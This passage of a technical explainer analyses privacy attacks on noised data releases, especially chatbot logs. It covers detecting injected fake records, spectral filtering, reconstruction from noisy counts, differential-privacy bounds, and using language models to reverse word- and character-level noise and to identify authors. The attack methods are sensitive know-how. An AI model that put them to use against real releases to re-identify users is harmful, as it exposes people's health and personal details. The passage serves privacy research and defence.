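| Short request with typing errors | 70% | 30% | 0.43 |
| Fluent, detailed request | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| Junk from scripts | 5% | 0% | 0 |

An attacker who deletes junk conversations, the rarest kind, removes no fakes. Deleting fluent requests works better, even though they look normal, because they are 2.8 times as common among the fakes as among real conversations. To find this out, the attacker needs a model of the noise as well as a model of real data. Knowing the publisher's method helps, and so does having a shadow dataset.

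### The limit on detection

If the fakes come from the same distribution as the real items, *q*(*x*) equals *p*(*x*) for every item. The likelihood ratio is then always 1, the posterior odds equal the prior odds, and every detector has an AUC of 0.5. A more powerful model would not help, because the item contains no information about whether it is fake.

It is hard to make fake conversations that can't be told apart from real ones. The fakes must match the real conversations in everything the publisher releases, including times, lengths and hashed addresses. They must also match as a group, since a hundred fakes that each look real may overuse the same phrase. Only more real conversations would match perfectly, and those come from other people who need protection too.

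For imperfect fakes, the limit depends on the total variation distance. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, defines this as the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. For fake and real items, it is

$$d=\max_S\,[\,q(S)-p(S)\,].$$

Any detector flags some set of items *S*. It is right about a share *q*(*S*) of the fakes and a share 1 − *p*(*S*) of the real items. If there are equally many of each, its accuracy is the average of the two:

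$$\frac{q(S)+1-p(S)}{2}\;\le\;\frac{1+d}{2}.$$

A detector reaches this limit by flagging every item with a likelihood ratio above 1. In the table, that means flagging only the fluent requests. The distance is 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45, so the best accuracy is 72.5%.

Looking at more features may help an attacker, because it can increase the distance. On Facebook1, node embeddings caught 93% of the fakes while flagging 10% of the real links, which proves a distance of at least 0.83. The best possible accuracy on equal numbers of fake and real links is therefore at least 91.5%. Counting shared friends caught only 56% of the fakes, which proves only that the distance is at least 0.46. Experiments can therefore show that noise is detectable but not that it is undetectable, since another detector may use features that earlier ones ignored.

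### Why the share of fakes matters

Suppose an attacker has a release of 1,000 records, 100 of them fake, and a detector with the rates just given for embeddings, which catches 93% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real records. Deleting every flagged record removes 93 fakes and 90 real records, so almost half of the deleted records are real. The remaining 817 records contain seven fakes, which lowers the fake share from 10% to under 1%.

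With the same 100 fakes in a release of 10,000 records, the detector also removes 990 real records, and its precision falls to 9%. The odds rule gives the same answer more directly. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.93/0.10, or 9.3, so it turns prior odds of 1 to 9 into roughly even odds, and prior odds of 1 to 99 into about 1 to 11.

The attacker can choose a stricter cutoff. At such a cutoff on the same graph, embeddings flagged 59% of the fake links and 1% of the real ones, a likelihood ratio of 59.

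| Release | Cutoff | Fakes removed | Real records removed | Precision | Fakes among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 records, 10% fake | Loose | 93 | 90 | 51% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 records, 10% fake | Strict | 59 | 9 | 87% | 4.4% |
| 10,000 records, 1% fake | Loose | 93 | 990 | 9% | 0.08% |
| 10,000 records, 1% fake | Strict | 59 | 99 | 37% | 0.4% |

A deleted record is more likely to be fake than real only if the likelihood ratio is larger than the number of real records per fake. If 1% of records are fake, the ratio must exceed 99, and even the strict cutoff doesn't reach that.

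How much the mistakes matter depends on what the reader wants from the logs. A safety researcher could tolerate losing a random 10% of the real conversations, but a plausibility detector deletes the strange ones, which may include the failures the researcher wanted to count.

Suppose an attacker is looking for one person and knows enough about them to narrow the search to two conversations, one real and one fake. The share of fakes in the whole release then no longer matters. If the attacker picks the less suspicious conversation, the chance of being right is the AUC, as long as this pair is no harder to tell apart than an average one. The link attack reached an AUC of 0.967 on this graph, which gives a 97% chance. So a low share of fakes protects the release against bulk cleaning, but gives much less protection to someone the attacker already knows a lot about.

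### Recovering totals from noisy values

Estimating how many records are fake is easier than identifying them. If the detector above flags 183 records out of 1,000, the share of fakes π must satisfy 0.93π + 0.10(1 − π) = 0.183, which gives 10%. The same approach works for the coin-toss survey, in which half of the people answer at random. Damien Desfontaines, in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, gives the example of 400 yes answers among 1,000. About 500 answers are random, and 250 of those are yes, so the true rate is about 150 out of 500, or 30%, although nobody can tell which of the 400 yes answers were random.

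*Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (Agrawal and Srikant, 2000) describes a method based on this difference between totals and individuals. Each person adds a random number to a value such as age or salary before sharing it. The collector knows the distribution of the noise, but not the number each person added.

To estimate the distribution of the true values, the collector first assumes that all values are equally common. The collector then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each possible true value is, given each person's noisy value. Averaging these probabilities over everyone gives a better estimate of the distribution, and the collector repeats the calculation with each new estimate until the estimate hardly changes.

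In one test, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, so a true value of 0.25 had a 95% chance of ending up between about −0.24 and 0.74. Agrawal and Srikant measured privacy by the width of such intervals. This one is 0.98 wide, nearly as wide as the range from 0 to 1. When plotted, the noisy values looked nothing like the originals, but the procedure recovered the shape of the original distribution.

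This measure overstates how well the noise hides individual values, because an attacker can also use the recovered distribution to guess them. Suppose the distribution shows that half the people have the value 0 and half have the value 1, and one person's noisy value is 0.3. With bell-curve noise of the same size, 0.3 is about 25 times as likely if the true value is 0 as if it is 1, so the attacker can be 96% sure that it is 0. The noise hides a value well only if many other values are also plausible.

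Agrawal and Srikant also keep each person's noise fixed. If people drew a new random number every time someone asked, an attacker could ask repeatedly and average the noise away. An attacker can do much the same with a single release if its columns are correlated.

### Why correlation lets noise out

Suppose a table lists how many messages each person sent to a chatbot on each of 25 days, and one person sends almost exactly 40 a day. The publisher adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 to every number, so the table might show 28 for one day and 53 for another. The average of the person's 25 noisy numbers is typically off by only about 2, and because their habits are steady, it is a good estimate for every day. If their usage on one day were unrelated to their usage on the others, the average would reveal little about any particular day.

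Few columns repeat each other this closely, but the same approach works for weaker patterns. *On the Privacy Preserving Properties of Random Data Perturbation Techniques* (Kargupta, Datta and colleagues, 2003) introduced a method called spectral filtering that finds the patterns automatically. The method treats each row as a point, with one dimension per column. When the columns are correlated, the points spread mostly along a few directions, while independent noise spreads evenly in all directions.

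The attacker first computes the covariance matrix of the noisy table, which records how much each pair of columns varies together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are directions in the space, and the eigenvalue of each one is the variance of the points along it. For a large table of pure noise with variance σ² and *Q* rows per column, random matrix theory puts the eigenvalues between

$$\sigma^2\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{Q}}\right)^2\quad\text{and}\quad\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{Q}}\right)^2.$$

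The attacker treats directions whose variance falls inside this range as noise, keeps those above it, and removes the part of every row that lies along the noise directions. One of Kargupta and colleagues' test tables had 300 rows and 35 columns, which puts the range at 0.43σ² to 1.80σ². The noise is spread equally across the 35 directions, so if the real data in this table varied along only three of them, the filter would remove 32/35 of the noise variance, or 91%, and almost none of the data.

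In the experiments, the filter recovered individual values reasonably well as long as the data varied at least as much as the noise. When the noise varied more than the data, the errors grew too large. The filter also worked on a sound recording, which is a single column of numbers, after Kargupta and colleagues cut it into equal pieces and set them side by side as columns. The result was close to the original waveform, although the noisy version looked very different. The filter did poorly on radar measurements of the ionosphere because their natural randomness overlapped with the added noise.

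They also report closely recovering a single column of values that they describe as independent. This result is harder to explain, because truly independent values would give the filter no pattern to use. The values were probably stored in an order that had a pattern.

Huang, Du and Chen (2005), in *Deriving private information from randomized data*, identified correlation in the data as the key factor. They built two reconstruction methods that use it and showed, in theory and in experiments, that higher correlation made reconstruction more accurate. *Determining Error Bounds for Spectral Filtering Based Reconstruction Methods* (2008) later made the risk easier to calculate by deriving an upper limit on the error of spectral filtering for different kinds of noise.

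Huang and colleagues also proposed a defence that gives the noise the same correlations as the data. Suppose a table has two columns, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The publisher adds independent noise with a variance of 1 to each column. Because the columns nearly always rise and fall together, the attacker knows that any large difference between them is mostly noise. With bell-curve data, the attacker's best estimate has an error variance of 0.37 per column, compared with 0.50 if the columns were unrelated. If the noise also has a correlation of 0.9, large differences are as rare in the noise as in the data, and the error variance returns to 0.50.

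The defence resembles the repair for social graphs, which gave fake links the same range of plausibility as real ones. It also has a similar benefit for honest users, since the noisy columns in this example still have a correlation of 0.9, whereas independent noise would cut it to 0.45.

Words in a sentence are correlated, so the rest of the sentence often makes a missing word easy to guess. An attacker can therefore filter out noise that replaces each word independently. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024) attack this kind of noise in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, using the posterior rule with the surrounding words as additional evidence.

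### Reconstructing secrets from noisy counts

A publisher may keep the records private and release only noisy statistics about them. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that this can also fail to protect the records. Their attack needs no model of what real data looks like, because the statistics contain enough repetition to expose the noise. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues explain the attack as follows in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (2020).

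A dataset covers *n* people, and each has a secret that is either 0 or 1, such as whether they discussed an illness with a chatbot. An attacker knows enough about everyone to describe groups of them by their characteristics. For every possible group, the attacker asks how many people have a 1 and gets an answer that is wrong by at most α*n*. The attacker then looks for any list of secrets that is consistent with all the answers. By the theorem, such a list is wrong about at most 4α*n* people. If the dataset has 1,000 people and each answer is off by up to 50, the attacker gets at least 800 secrets right.

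The true list is always consistent with the answers, so the search always finds a list. If that list were wrong about more than 4α*n* people, it would contain more than 2α*n* mistakes of the same kind, such as marking people 0 who should be 1. One of the questions was about exactly the people affected by those mistakes. For that group, the true count and the count from the list would differ by more than 2α*n*, so they could not both be within α*n* of the answer, and the attacker would have rejected the list.

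Asking about every group takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> questions, which is impossible for any dataset of useful size. Dinur and Nissim therefore gave a faster attack that uses linear programming to find the secrets and needs only a number of random questions proportional to *n*. It works if the errors are well below √*n*, which for 10,000 people means well below 100, or 1% of the total. Later researchers showed that a fast attack is still possible if at least 75% of the answers have small errors, even when the rest are far less accurate.

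The US Census Bureau carried out a large reconstruction in 2018, and Cohen and colleagues say this motivated its use of differential privacy for the 2020 census. They also warn that blocking reconstruction does not make a release private. For example, a publisher could answer every question from a random half of the records. No attacker could then reconstruct most of the secrets in the other half, but the answers might reveal everything about the people in the sampled half.

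### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy also caps a likelihood ratio, as *What does ε-differential privacy mean?* explains, but this ratio compares two datasets that differ in one person's data. The attacker wants to know which one produced the release. The posterior odds can be at most *e*<sup>ε</sup> times the prior odds. The table shows how certain an attacker can become about one person, given three initial levels of certainty.

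| Privacy budget | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 52% | 11% | 1.1% |
| ε = 1 | 73% | 23% | 2.7% |
| ε = 4 | 98% | 86% | 36% |
| ε = 10 | 99.995% | 99.96% | 99.6% |

The detection bound gives the same figures for even odds. At ε = 1, the total variation distance between the two sets of possible releases is at most 0.46, and (1 + 0.46)/2 is 0.73. The cap also limits any statistical test about a person, as Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) explain in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*. At ε = 1, a test that wrongly reports someone's presence in the data 5% of the time can correctly report it at most 14% of the time. At ε = 4 this limit is 98%, so the test could be nearly perfect.

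Hiding the fakes and achieving differential privacy are separate problems. A publisher could add invented records to a differentially private release and label them all as invented without weakening the guarantee. Fakes that nobody can detect give almost no differential privacy if the real records are still there. For example, an attacker might suspect that Maria Keller's sister or brother wrote the message about her chemotherapy. The message is certain to appear in the release if the writer is in the data, but otherwise it appears only if a fake matches it word for word. With 1,000 fakes, each with a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of being that message, the likelihood ratio is at least 10<sup>27</sup>, so ε is at least 62.

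Differential privacy also doesn't prevent conclusions about someone that don't depend on their own data. Kifer and colleagues use the example of a study that followed volunteers from 1952 to 1972 and linked smoking to cancer. An insurer can use it to raise the premiums of a smoker born after 1972, but the study cannot have leaked that smoker's data, because it never included them. Similarly, a chat log might show that people who ask a certain set of questions are usually pregnant, and a reader could apply that to someone who has never used the chatbot.

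### Why small budgets add up

*A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) lists composition and post-processing among the core properties of differential privacy. Composition describes how privacy loss accumulates when a publisher applies several noisy procedures to the same data. If the procedures draw their noise independently, the likelihood ratios multiply, so the privacy budgets add. Steinke gives the example of an employer who sees regular counts of how many staff receive prenatal care. Each count looks harmless, but if the count rises on the day a woman joins the company, the employer can guess that she is receiving that care.

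A typical WildChat conversation contains 45 words from the user. At ε = 1 per word, the limit on the likelihood ratio for the conversation is *e*<sup>45</sup>, or about 35 billion billion. A user with 20 such conversations in the release would have a total budget of ε = 900.

One could object that this is the worst case and very rare. Steinke shows that simple addition is the best possible rule for pure differential privacy, but the outputs that reach its limit can be extremely unlikely. In his example, every random draw has to fall on the same side, which happens about once in 35 trillion tries with 45 draws. Looser definitions that ignore very unlikely outputs allow smaller totals.

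But typical outputs can still be revealing. Suppose the noise on each word works like the coin-toss survey, with two possible outputs and ε = 1. Each output then favours the true word 73% of the time. Over 45 words, the evidence for the true message adds up to about 21 on average, on the same logarithmic scale as ε, so a typical release favours it over a message that differs in every word by a factor of about a billion. To keep the total budget at 1, the publisher would have to set ε at 1/45 per word. Each output would then favour the true word only 50.6% of the time, making the text almost pure noise.

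Two messages that differ in only one word are much harder to tell apart, because only the budget for that word counts. A per-word budget of 1 offers this protection only if the other words stay the same, which they rarely do in real text. If the message had been about a holiday instead of chemotherapy, most of the other words would have been different too, and each would have given the attacker a little more evidence.

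Many word-noise methods also use a weaker definition called metric differential privacy. It changes the limit on the likelihood ratio to *e*<sup>ε*d*</sup>, where *d* is the distance in meaning between two possible words (Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues, 2025, *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*). With ε = 1, words at a distance of 0.5 get an effective budget of 0.5, while words at a distance of 6 get a budget of 6. An attacker might therefore struggle to tell whether the original word was "Leeds" or "York", but find it much easier to rule out "radiotherapy". This makes it hard to judge the strength of the protection from a per-word ε without knowing the scale of the distances.

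### Why later processing cannot break the limit

Post-processing cannot weaken the guarantee, a property listed beside composition in Gaboardi's lecture slides *Differential Privacy*. This holds because every result of a later calculation corresponds to some set of possible releases, and the definition already covers every such set. Even with a far better language model than any that exists today, an attacker who was 50% certain of something about one person could not become more than 73% certain from a release with ε = 1.

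Better models and other sources of data can still help an attacker by improving the starting point. An attacker who is already 90% sure from other evidence could reach 96% with the same release. Immunity to later processing is valuable only when the budget is small. At a document budget of 45, the limit is so high that an attacker could reconstruct the whole text without exceeding it.

### What a plausibility attack needs

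An attacker can separate the noise from the data, and gain something by it, under these conditions:

- The release still contains the real records or strong traces of them. A differentially private release with a small budget for each person does not.
- The noise differs from real data in some way that the attacker can measure.
- The attacker can estimate how likely an item is under the noise as well as in real data, either from knowing the publisher's method or from a shadow dataset.
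- If the noise is inside a record, the rest of the record helps to predict the altered part, and the noise does not follow the same patterns.
- If the noise consists of injected records, the likelihood ratio of a flagged record is larger than the number of real records per fake, or the attacker has already narrowed the search to a few candidates.

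## Undoing word-by-word noise

To undo word noise, an attacker has to find the words that changed and guess what they were before. The first step is useful on its own because it shows which words are original. In the message about chemotherapy, an attacker who knows that the noise did not change "Maria" or "Norvik" may be able to find the writer without recovering "Leeds".

### How the noise works

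Some methods add noise to word embeddings, the same kind of vectors that the graph attack used for people. Words with related meanings have similar embeddings. One method, MadLib, adds random noise to a word's embedding and releases the word whose embedding is nearest the result. This is often the original word if there is little noise, but can be almost any word if there is a lot.

A word in a sparse region may have no close neighbours, so the search keeps returning the original. A later method, Mahalanobis, reshapes the noise to deal with this. Another, 1-Diffractor, arranges the words in a line and moves a random number of steps along it.

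SanText and CusText instead draw the replacement from a list, and give similar words a better chance. If *u*(*x*, *y*) is the similarity of two words on a scale from 0 to 1, CusText replaces *x* with *y* with probability

$$\Pr(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\varepsilon u(x,y)/2}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\varepsilon u(x,y')/2}},$$

where the sum runs over the list. The original word is on the list too, with a similarity of 1. Tong and colleagues used the default list length of 20 words. If the other 19 words all have a similarity of 0.5, the original has a 13% chance of staying at ε = 4. At ε = 1 it has a 6% chance, close to the 5% of a blind draw.

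Even at a very small ε, a reader who knows the lists can narrow the original word down to 20 candidates. SanText hides a word among far more candidates, over 15,000 in a collection of film reviews. It uses word frequencies in a reference text to decide which words are sensitive.

All these methods replace each word independently with a single word. The released text therefore has as many words as the original but is usually ungrammatical.

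### Finding the changed words

Meisenbacher and colleagues print an email from the Enron collection before and after adding noise. The original includes "thought we'd do bolinas weekend after your b-day" (Bolinas is a town in California). MadLib at ε = 20 changed this to "thought we'd do bolinas tomorrow before deliver b-day".

A language model can score each word by how surprising it is given the words before it. If the model gives a word probability *p*, the surprise is log₂(1/*p*) bits. The probabilities below are made up, but a real model would probably rank the words similarly.

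| Released word | Original word | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| bolinas | bolinas | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 bits |
| tomorrow | weekend | 1 in 30 | 5 bits |
| before | after | 1 in 60 | 6 bits |
| deliver | your | 1 in 50,000 | 16 bits |
| b-day | b-day | 1 in 500 | 9 bits |

An attacker who flags every word above 10 bits catches "deliver" but misses "tomorrow" and "before", because both fit the sentence. The attacker also wrongly flags "bolinas", which was in the original text, so precision is 50% and recall is 33%. Flagging "bolinas" is a serious mistake because a rare place name helps identify someone.

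The attacker also needs the other half of the odds rule, the probability that the noise would produce each word. If "bolinas" has few close neighbours in the embedding space, the noise will seldom turn other words into it, so a "bolinas" in the release is probably genuine. An attacker who knows the method can estimate these probabilities by running it on ordinary text and counting how often each word comes out.

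At strict settings, the noise is easy to detect, but little of the original text is left to recover. At ε = 1, the same email began "tabloid collingwood mules". Meisenbacher and colleagues measured this effect with perplexity, which reflects how poorly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 1,000 means that, on average, the model predicted each word no better than if it were choosing among 1,000 equally likely words. On Yelp reviews, text from MadLib at ε = 1 had an average perplexity of 1,964, compared with 1,004 for SanText at ε = 1 and 108 for 1-Diffractor at ε = 2.

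### Guessing the original words

Tong and colleagues worked out the best possible guess. Suppose the release contains the word *y*. If the attacker ignores the rest of the sentence, the best guess is the word *x* with the largest value of

$$\Pr(y\mid x)\,\Pr(x).$$

The first factor is the chance that the noise turns *x* into *y*, and the second is how common *x* is. If the attacker also uses the other released words, *c*, the best guess has the largest value of

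$$\Pr(y\mid x)\,\Pr(x)\,\Pr(c\mid x,y).$$

The proof is that the chance a guess is right equals the posterior probability of the guessed word, and the rule always picks the word for which this probability is highest.

In the noisy version of the chemotherapy message, "My sister" became "My cousin". The table applies the rule to three possible originals, again with made-up numbers.

| Possible original | Chance that noise gives "cousin" | Uses per 100,000 words | Product without context | Fit with the other words | Product with context |
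|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cousin | 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| sister | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| brother | 0.2 | 35 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Without context, the best guess is "brother", with a 41% chance of being right. The message later mentions "her boss", which makes "brother" unlikely, so with context the best guess is "sister", at 69%. The rule can also be used to find changed words, because "cousin" itself is one of the candidates. Here it has a 23% chance of being the original, so the attacker can be 77% sure that the word changed.

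A real attacker can calculate the first of these probabilities from the published method but has to estimate the others. Tong and colleagues did so using a shadow dataset of 1,000 sentences, drawn from the same collection as the 20,000 private sentences but with no overlap. They used word frequencies in the shadow sentences to estimate Pr(*x*). They added a small constant to every frequency because the rule would otherwise never produce a word missing from the shadow sentences.

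The context factor is harder to estimate because almost every context is unique. Tong and colleagues made 100 noisy copies of each shadow sentence and used the simple rule to guess the original words. They then fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to classify each guess as right or wrong. Each training example paired a noisy sentence with the same sentence after the guess had replaced the noisy word, and they labelled it using the true word, which they knew. In the attack itself, the attacker uses the simple rule to pick ten candidates, then multiplies each one's score by BERT's probability that it is right.

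They tested this on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, with CusText at ε = 4. The full attack recovered 50.3% of the sensitive words, which are the words the method sets out to protect, about 46% more than an earlier attack that trained a model to map noisy words back to their originals. Always taking the simple rule's first choice recovered 47.0%, so context added only about three percentage points. Context mattered more with SanText, where the attacker has thousands of candidates. On the same reviews at ε = 2, it raised the estimated limit on recovery by 30%.

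For the CusText test, Tong and colleagues estimate the limit at 52.5%, so their attack came close to it. The estimate assumes the attacker knows the true word frequencies of the private sentences, but it still relies on BERT to judge the context, so a better language model could exceed it. Tong and colleagues say calculating the exact limit is an open problem.

A recovery rate of 50% can also overstate how much private information an attacker has recovered. The score includes words that the random draw left unchanged, provided the attacker doesn't change them either. Guessing common words also raises the score. If one word accounts for half of all uses of the 20 words on its list, an attacker who always guesses that word is right half the time, whatever the value of ε. Rare words are harder to recover this way, and they tend to be the identifying ones. However, Tong and colleagues' methods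 also improved on earlier attacks at recovering people's names from Yelp reviews.

The attack depends on having suitable shadow data. When Tong and colleagues used film reviews to attack a collection of questions and encyclopedia text, the attack did only about as well as earlier ones. This would be a small obstacle for chat logs, because WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M contain millions of real conversations that an attacker could use as shadow data.

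### Restoring whole documents

Meisenbacher and colleagues asked a general-purpose language model to repair whole texts. They showed it three pairs of noisy and original texts, then gave it a new noisy text to restore at the same length. They used Yelp reviews by ten authors, Enron emails by 28 and posts by 50 on a mental-health forum.

The privacy test used a classifier trained to recognise each author's writing. One version of this attacker was trained on clean text, and a stronger version was trained on text noised in the same way as the released text. The table shows the results for SanText at ε = 1 per word. Similarity measures how close a text's meaning is to that of its original, where 1 is a perfect match.

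| Text | Similarity to the original | Perplexity | Authors named after learning from clean text | Authors named after learning from treated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, noisy | 0.398 | 1,004 | 41.7% | 84.8% |
| Yelp, restored by GPT-4o mini | 0.544 | 83 | 32.1% | 73.9% |
| Yelp, restored by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.499 | 669 | 46.4% | 80.4% |
| Enron, noisy | 0.341 | 1,903 | 5.7% | 15.3% |
| Enron, restored by GPT-4o mini | 0.439 | 198 | 18.9% | 17.8% |
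| Enron, restored by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.378 | 1,665 | 9.2% | 11.9% |

Both models brought the Yelp reviews closer to their original meaning. But GPT-4o mini made it harder for the clean-text attacker to identify the author, while Gemini made it easier. This attacker identified the author correctly 95% of the time on the original reviews.

Restoring the meaning can hide the author because the model writes in its own style. The Enron writer typed in lower case and wrote "b-day", and the noise left both habits in place. GPT-4o mini added capital letters and changed "b-day" to "birthday". Gemini seems to have rewritten less, since the perplexity of the Yelp reviews stayed much higher. It may have removed enough noise to help the classifier while keeping more of each author's wording.

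On the Enron emails, both models helped the clean-text attacker. GPT-4o mini raised the attacker's success rate from 5.7% to 18.9%, compared with 38% on the original emails. Always naming the most prolific author would be right about 8% of the time. Office workers probably keep writing about the same colleagues and projects, so the meaning of an email helps identify its author. The forum posts can't show which effect is more common, because even on the original posts the attacker did no better than someone who always named the same author.

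The last column matters most, because a serious attacker would learn from noisy text. On Yelp, this attacker identified 84.8% of the authors without restoring the text, and both restorations lowered the rate. The task was easy, with ten authors who had each written more than 1,300 reviews. Even so, the result shows that word-by-word noise leaves much of a person's style intact.

MadLib at ε = 1, an extreme case, turned the Yelp reviews into gibberish, with an average similarity of 0.168, yet the stronger attacker still identified 73.5% of the authors. This is probably largely because replacing words one for one preserves a review's length and punctuation. After GPT-4o mini rewrote the gibberish, the rate fell to 25.6%, not far above the roughly 17% an attacker would get by always naming the most prolific author.

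Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore suggest that publishers do the rewriting themselves before release. By the post-processing rule, this cannot weaken the differential privacy guarantee, but it does make classifiers trained on the text less accurate. On the forum posts, a classifier trained on the original posts identified the type of problem 72% of the time, compared with 63% for one trained on SanText's noisy versions and 55% for one trained on GPT-4o mini's rewritings.

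The rewritten texts also contain invented facts. The Enron writer had a class all day on a Saturday. SanText at ε = 3 garbled this, and GPT-4o mini turned the result into a story in which "poor Hannibal got a terrible headache". Similarity can therefore rise even when the rewritten text contains false details, and a reader who has only that text cannot tell which details are true.

### Texts the model already knows

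Language models can also restore altered words by recalling their training data. *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models* (Pang, Lu et al., 2024) tested this on 284 short Wikipedia passages assumed to be in the models' training data. One was about the 2014 Eurovision Song Contest. MadLib changed "59th edition" to "31st page", Copenhagen to Lewisham and Denmark to the Netherlands, but left "eurovision song" and "2014" unchanged. GPT-4 restored all three facts from these clues.

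In their headline result, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 94% of passages at ε = 12, where success means recovering at least one of the names, dates, numbers or similar details that the noise removed. The share of removed details that the model recovered is a better measure.

| Model and texts | Measure | ε = 12 | ε = 8 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, texts assumed known | At least one detail recovered | 94.0% | 77.1% | 9.2% |
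| | Share of details recovered | 56.4% | 26.8% | 1.0% |
| OPT-6.7B, texts not seen in training | At least one detail recovered | 63.6% | 45.4% | 4.3% |
| | Share of details recovered | 17.5% | 8.5% | 0.5% |

Private conversations are usually not in a model's training data, so the results for unseen texts are more relevant to chat logs. Pang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, OPT-6.7B, on pairs of noisy and original texts. At ε = 12, it recovered 17.5% of the details from unseen Wikipedia passages and 19.5% from passages in its training data. Memory seems to have helped it very little. Most of what it recovered must have come from the surviving words and general knowledge, which would also help with a private conversation. However, the details include languages, percentages and words such as "second", which rarely identify anyone.

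The models that Pang and colleagues and Meisenbacher and colleagues tested date from early 2025 or before, and current models are much better at drawing conclusions from context. In the optimal rule, a better model improves the estimates of how common a word is and how well it fits the sentence, but it cannot change the probabilities built into the noise.

The differences among the older models fit this pattern. At ε = 12, GPT-3.5 recovered 32% of the details and GPT-4o recovered 47%. At ε = 4, both recovered 0.7%, and no model recovered more than 1.5%. Results at lenient settings therefore probably understate what an attacker can do today. At strict settings, better models may gain much less, because few clues survive.

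Mao and Zhao (2026) argue in *LLMs as Linguistic Chameleons* that any method that preserves the meaning of a text also leaves clues for reconstructing it. Their alternative replaces the meaning and keeps the sentence structure, so a sentence about a thief robbing a bank might become one about a waiter wiping a table. The user keeps a codebook to translate the chatbot's answer back. They report that this reduces reconstruction in several kinds of attack. The method suits private messages to a chatbot better than published logs, because a researcher counting medical questions needs to see which ones are medical.

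### Noise on single characters

Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy*, add noise to letters instead of words. They designed the method for people who want to hide personal details from the company that runs a chatbot. The user's software keeps each character with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+93}$$

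and otherwise replaces it with one of the other 93 printable characters, chosen at random. The chatbot then repairs the text before it answers.

The method relies on the difference between common and rare words. In one example, "Pje2$e c4pq a d&ctBr" is still recognisable as "Please call a doctor". But "Ch%r$y" could be Cherry, Charly or Sherry, and the rest of the sentence gives no reason to pick the true name, Chervy.

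At ε = 5.5, each character has a 72% chance of staying unchanged, so a six-letter word stays unchanged only 14% of the time. Batan Arachchige and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on medical records in which people had marked the names, places and other identifying details.

| ε per character | Ordinary words restored | Sensitive words restored |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 4.7% | 0.01% |
| 5.0 | 42.9% | 6.0% |
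| 5.5 | 70.0% | 17.9% |
| 6.0 | 83.1% | 33.9% |
| 6.5 | 89.2% | 64.0% |

The model recovered sensitive words at about the rate expected for strings of random characters, so it was doing little more than copying the words that the noise had left unchanged. At ε = 5.5, a second attempt raised the rate only from 17.9% to 19.3%. Full names were harder to restore than single names, and streets were harder than cities.

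But the safe range of ε is narrow. Raising it from 5.5 to 6.5 more than triples the share of sensitive words restored. The best setting also depends on the model, and Batan Arachchige and colleagues tested only GPT-4o mini and the small Llama 3.1 8B. They recommend choosing ε by testing against a strong model, which today would mean one much stronger than either.

They also warn that an attacker with a list of patients or employees could try each name in turn. At ε = 5.5, a letter is 245 times as likely to appear at a given position in the noisy name if the true name has that letter there as if it has a different one. A six-letter name keeps at least four of its letters about 78% of the time. That would often be enough to pick the right name from a list of a few thousand.

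### What the same ε means in different methods

The experiments in this section used ε = 4 per word for CusText, ε = 12 per word for MadLib and ε = 5.5 per character. These numbers don't show which method protects people best, because each method applies ε to something different.

Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, therefore measured the privacy loss directly. They gave an attacker a rewritten text and two possible originals, and counted how often the attacker picked the right one in 10,000 trials. Differential privacy limits this success rate (to 73% at ε = 1, for example), so the observed rate gives a minimum for the true loss. With 10,000 trials, the largest loss the test can show is about 7.5.

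They tested six methods for rewriting text, not including SanText or CusText. One test message came from a customer asking a company not to share their name or email address. At a stated ε of 1,000, DP-Prompt returned the message almost word for word, while ADePT returned nonsense that began "sues run barcelona". Across four datasets, ADePT and a similar method, DP-BART, had measured losses near zero even at ε = 2,500, while most of the others leaked much more. The main reason is that the stated ε covers a whole sentence in ADePT and DP-BART, but only a single token (a word or part of one) in DP-Prompt and two of the others.

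A low measured loss can also be misleading. DP-BART adds noise to an internal representation of a sentence and then turns the result back into text. At ε = 2,500, Li and colleagues could nearly always match the internal representation to the original sentence. The released text was harder to match because the software had turned the representation into generic sentences, so a version that writes better might remove that protection.

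### Why conversations leak more

A chat log usually contains both sides of the conversation, and chatbots often repeat what people tell them. After the chemotherapy message, the assistant might reply, "I'm sorry to hear about Maria's diagnosis. Here is a letter to her manager at Norvik Foods." If the publisher adds noise only to the user's words, a reader can recover the originals from the reply without a language model.

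Deleting the user's prompts and keeping the replies would not solve this. Pang and colleagues cite several earlier studies that reconstructed people's prompts from the replies alone. A draft letter can be especially revealing because it may contain nearly every fact in the request.

The publisher could also add noise to the replies, but the attacker would then have two noisy copies of many words, and the privacy budgets of the copies add up. Every further mention adds another copy. Under character noise at ε = 5.5, a six-letter name that appears once survives intact 14% of the time. If it appears five times with fresh noise each time, the attacker can line up the copies and choose the most common letter in each position. This usually recovers the whole name, because every true letter appears at least twice in about 87% of cases, and two copies seldom have the same wrong letter in the same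 position.

If a user mentions chemotherapy in every message, word-by-word noise may replace it with "radiotherapy" in one message, "tumour" in another and "oncology" in a third. Together, the three replacements make the original word much easier to guess than any one of them would. Methods that add noise to each word separately do nothing to prevent this.

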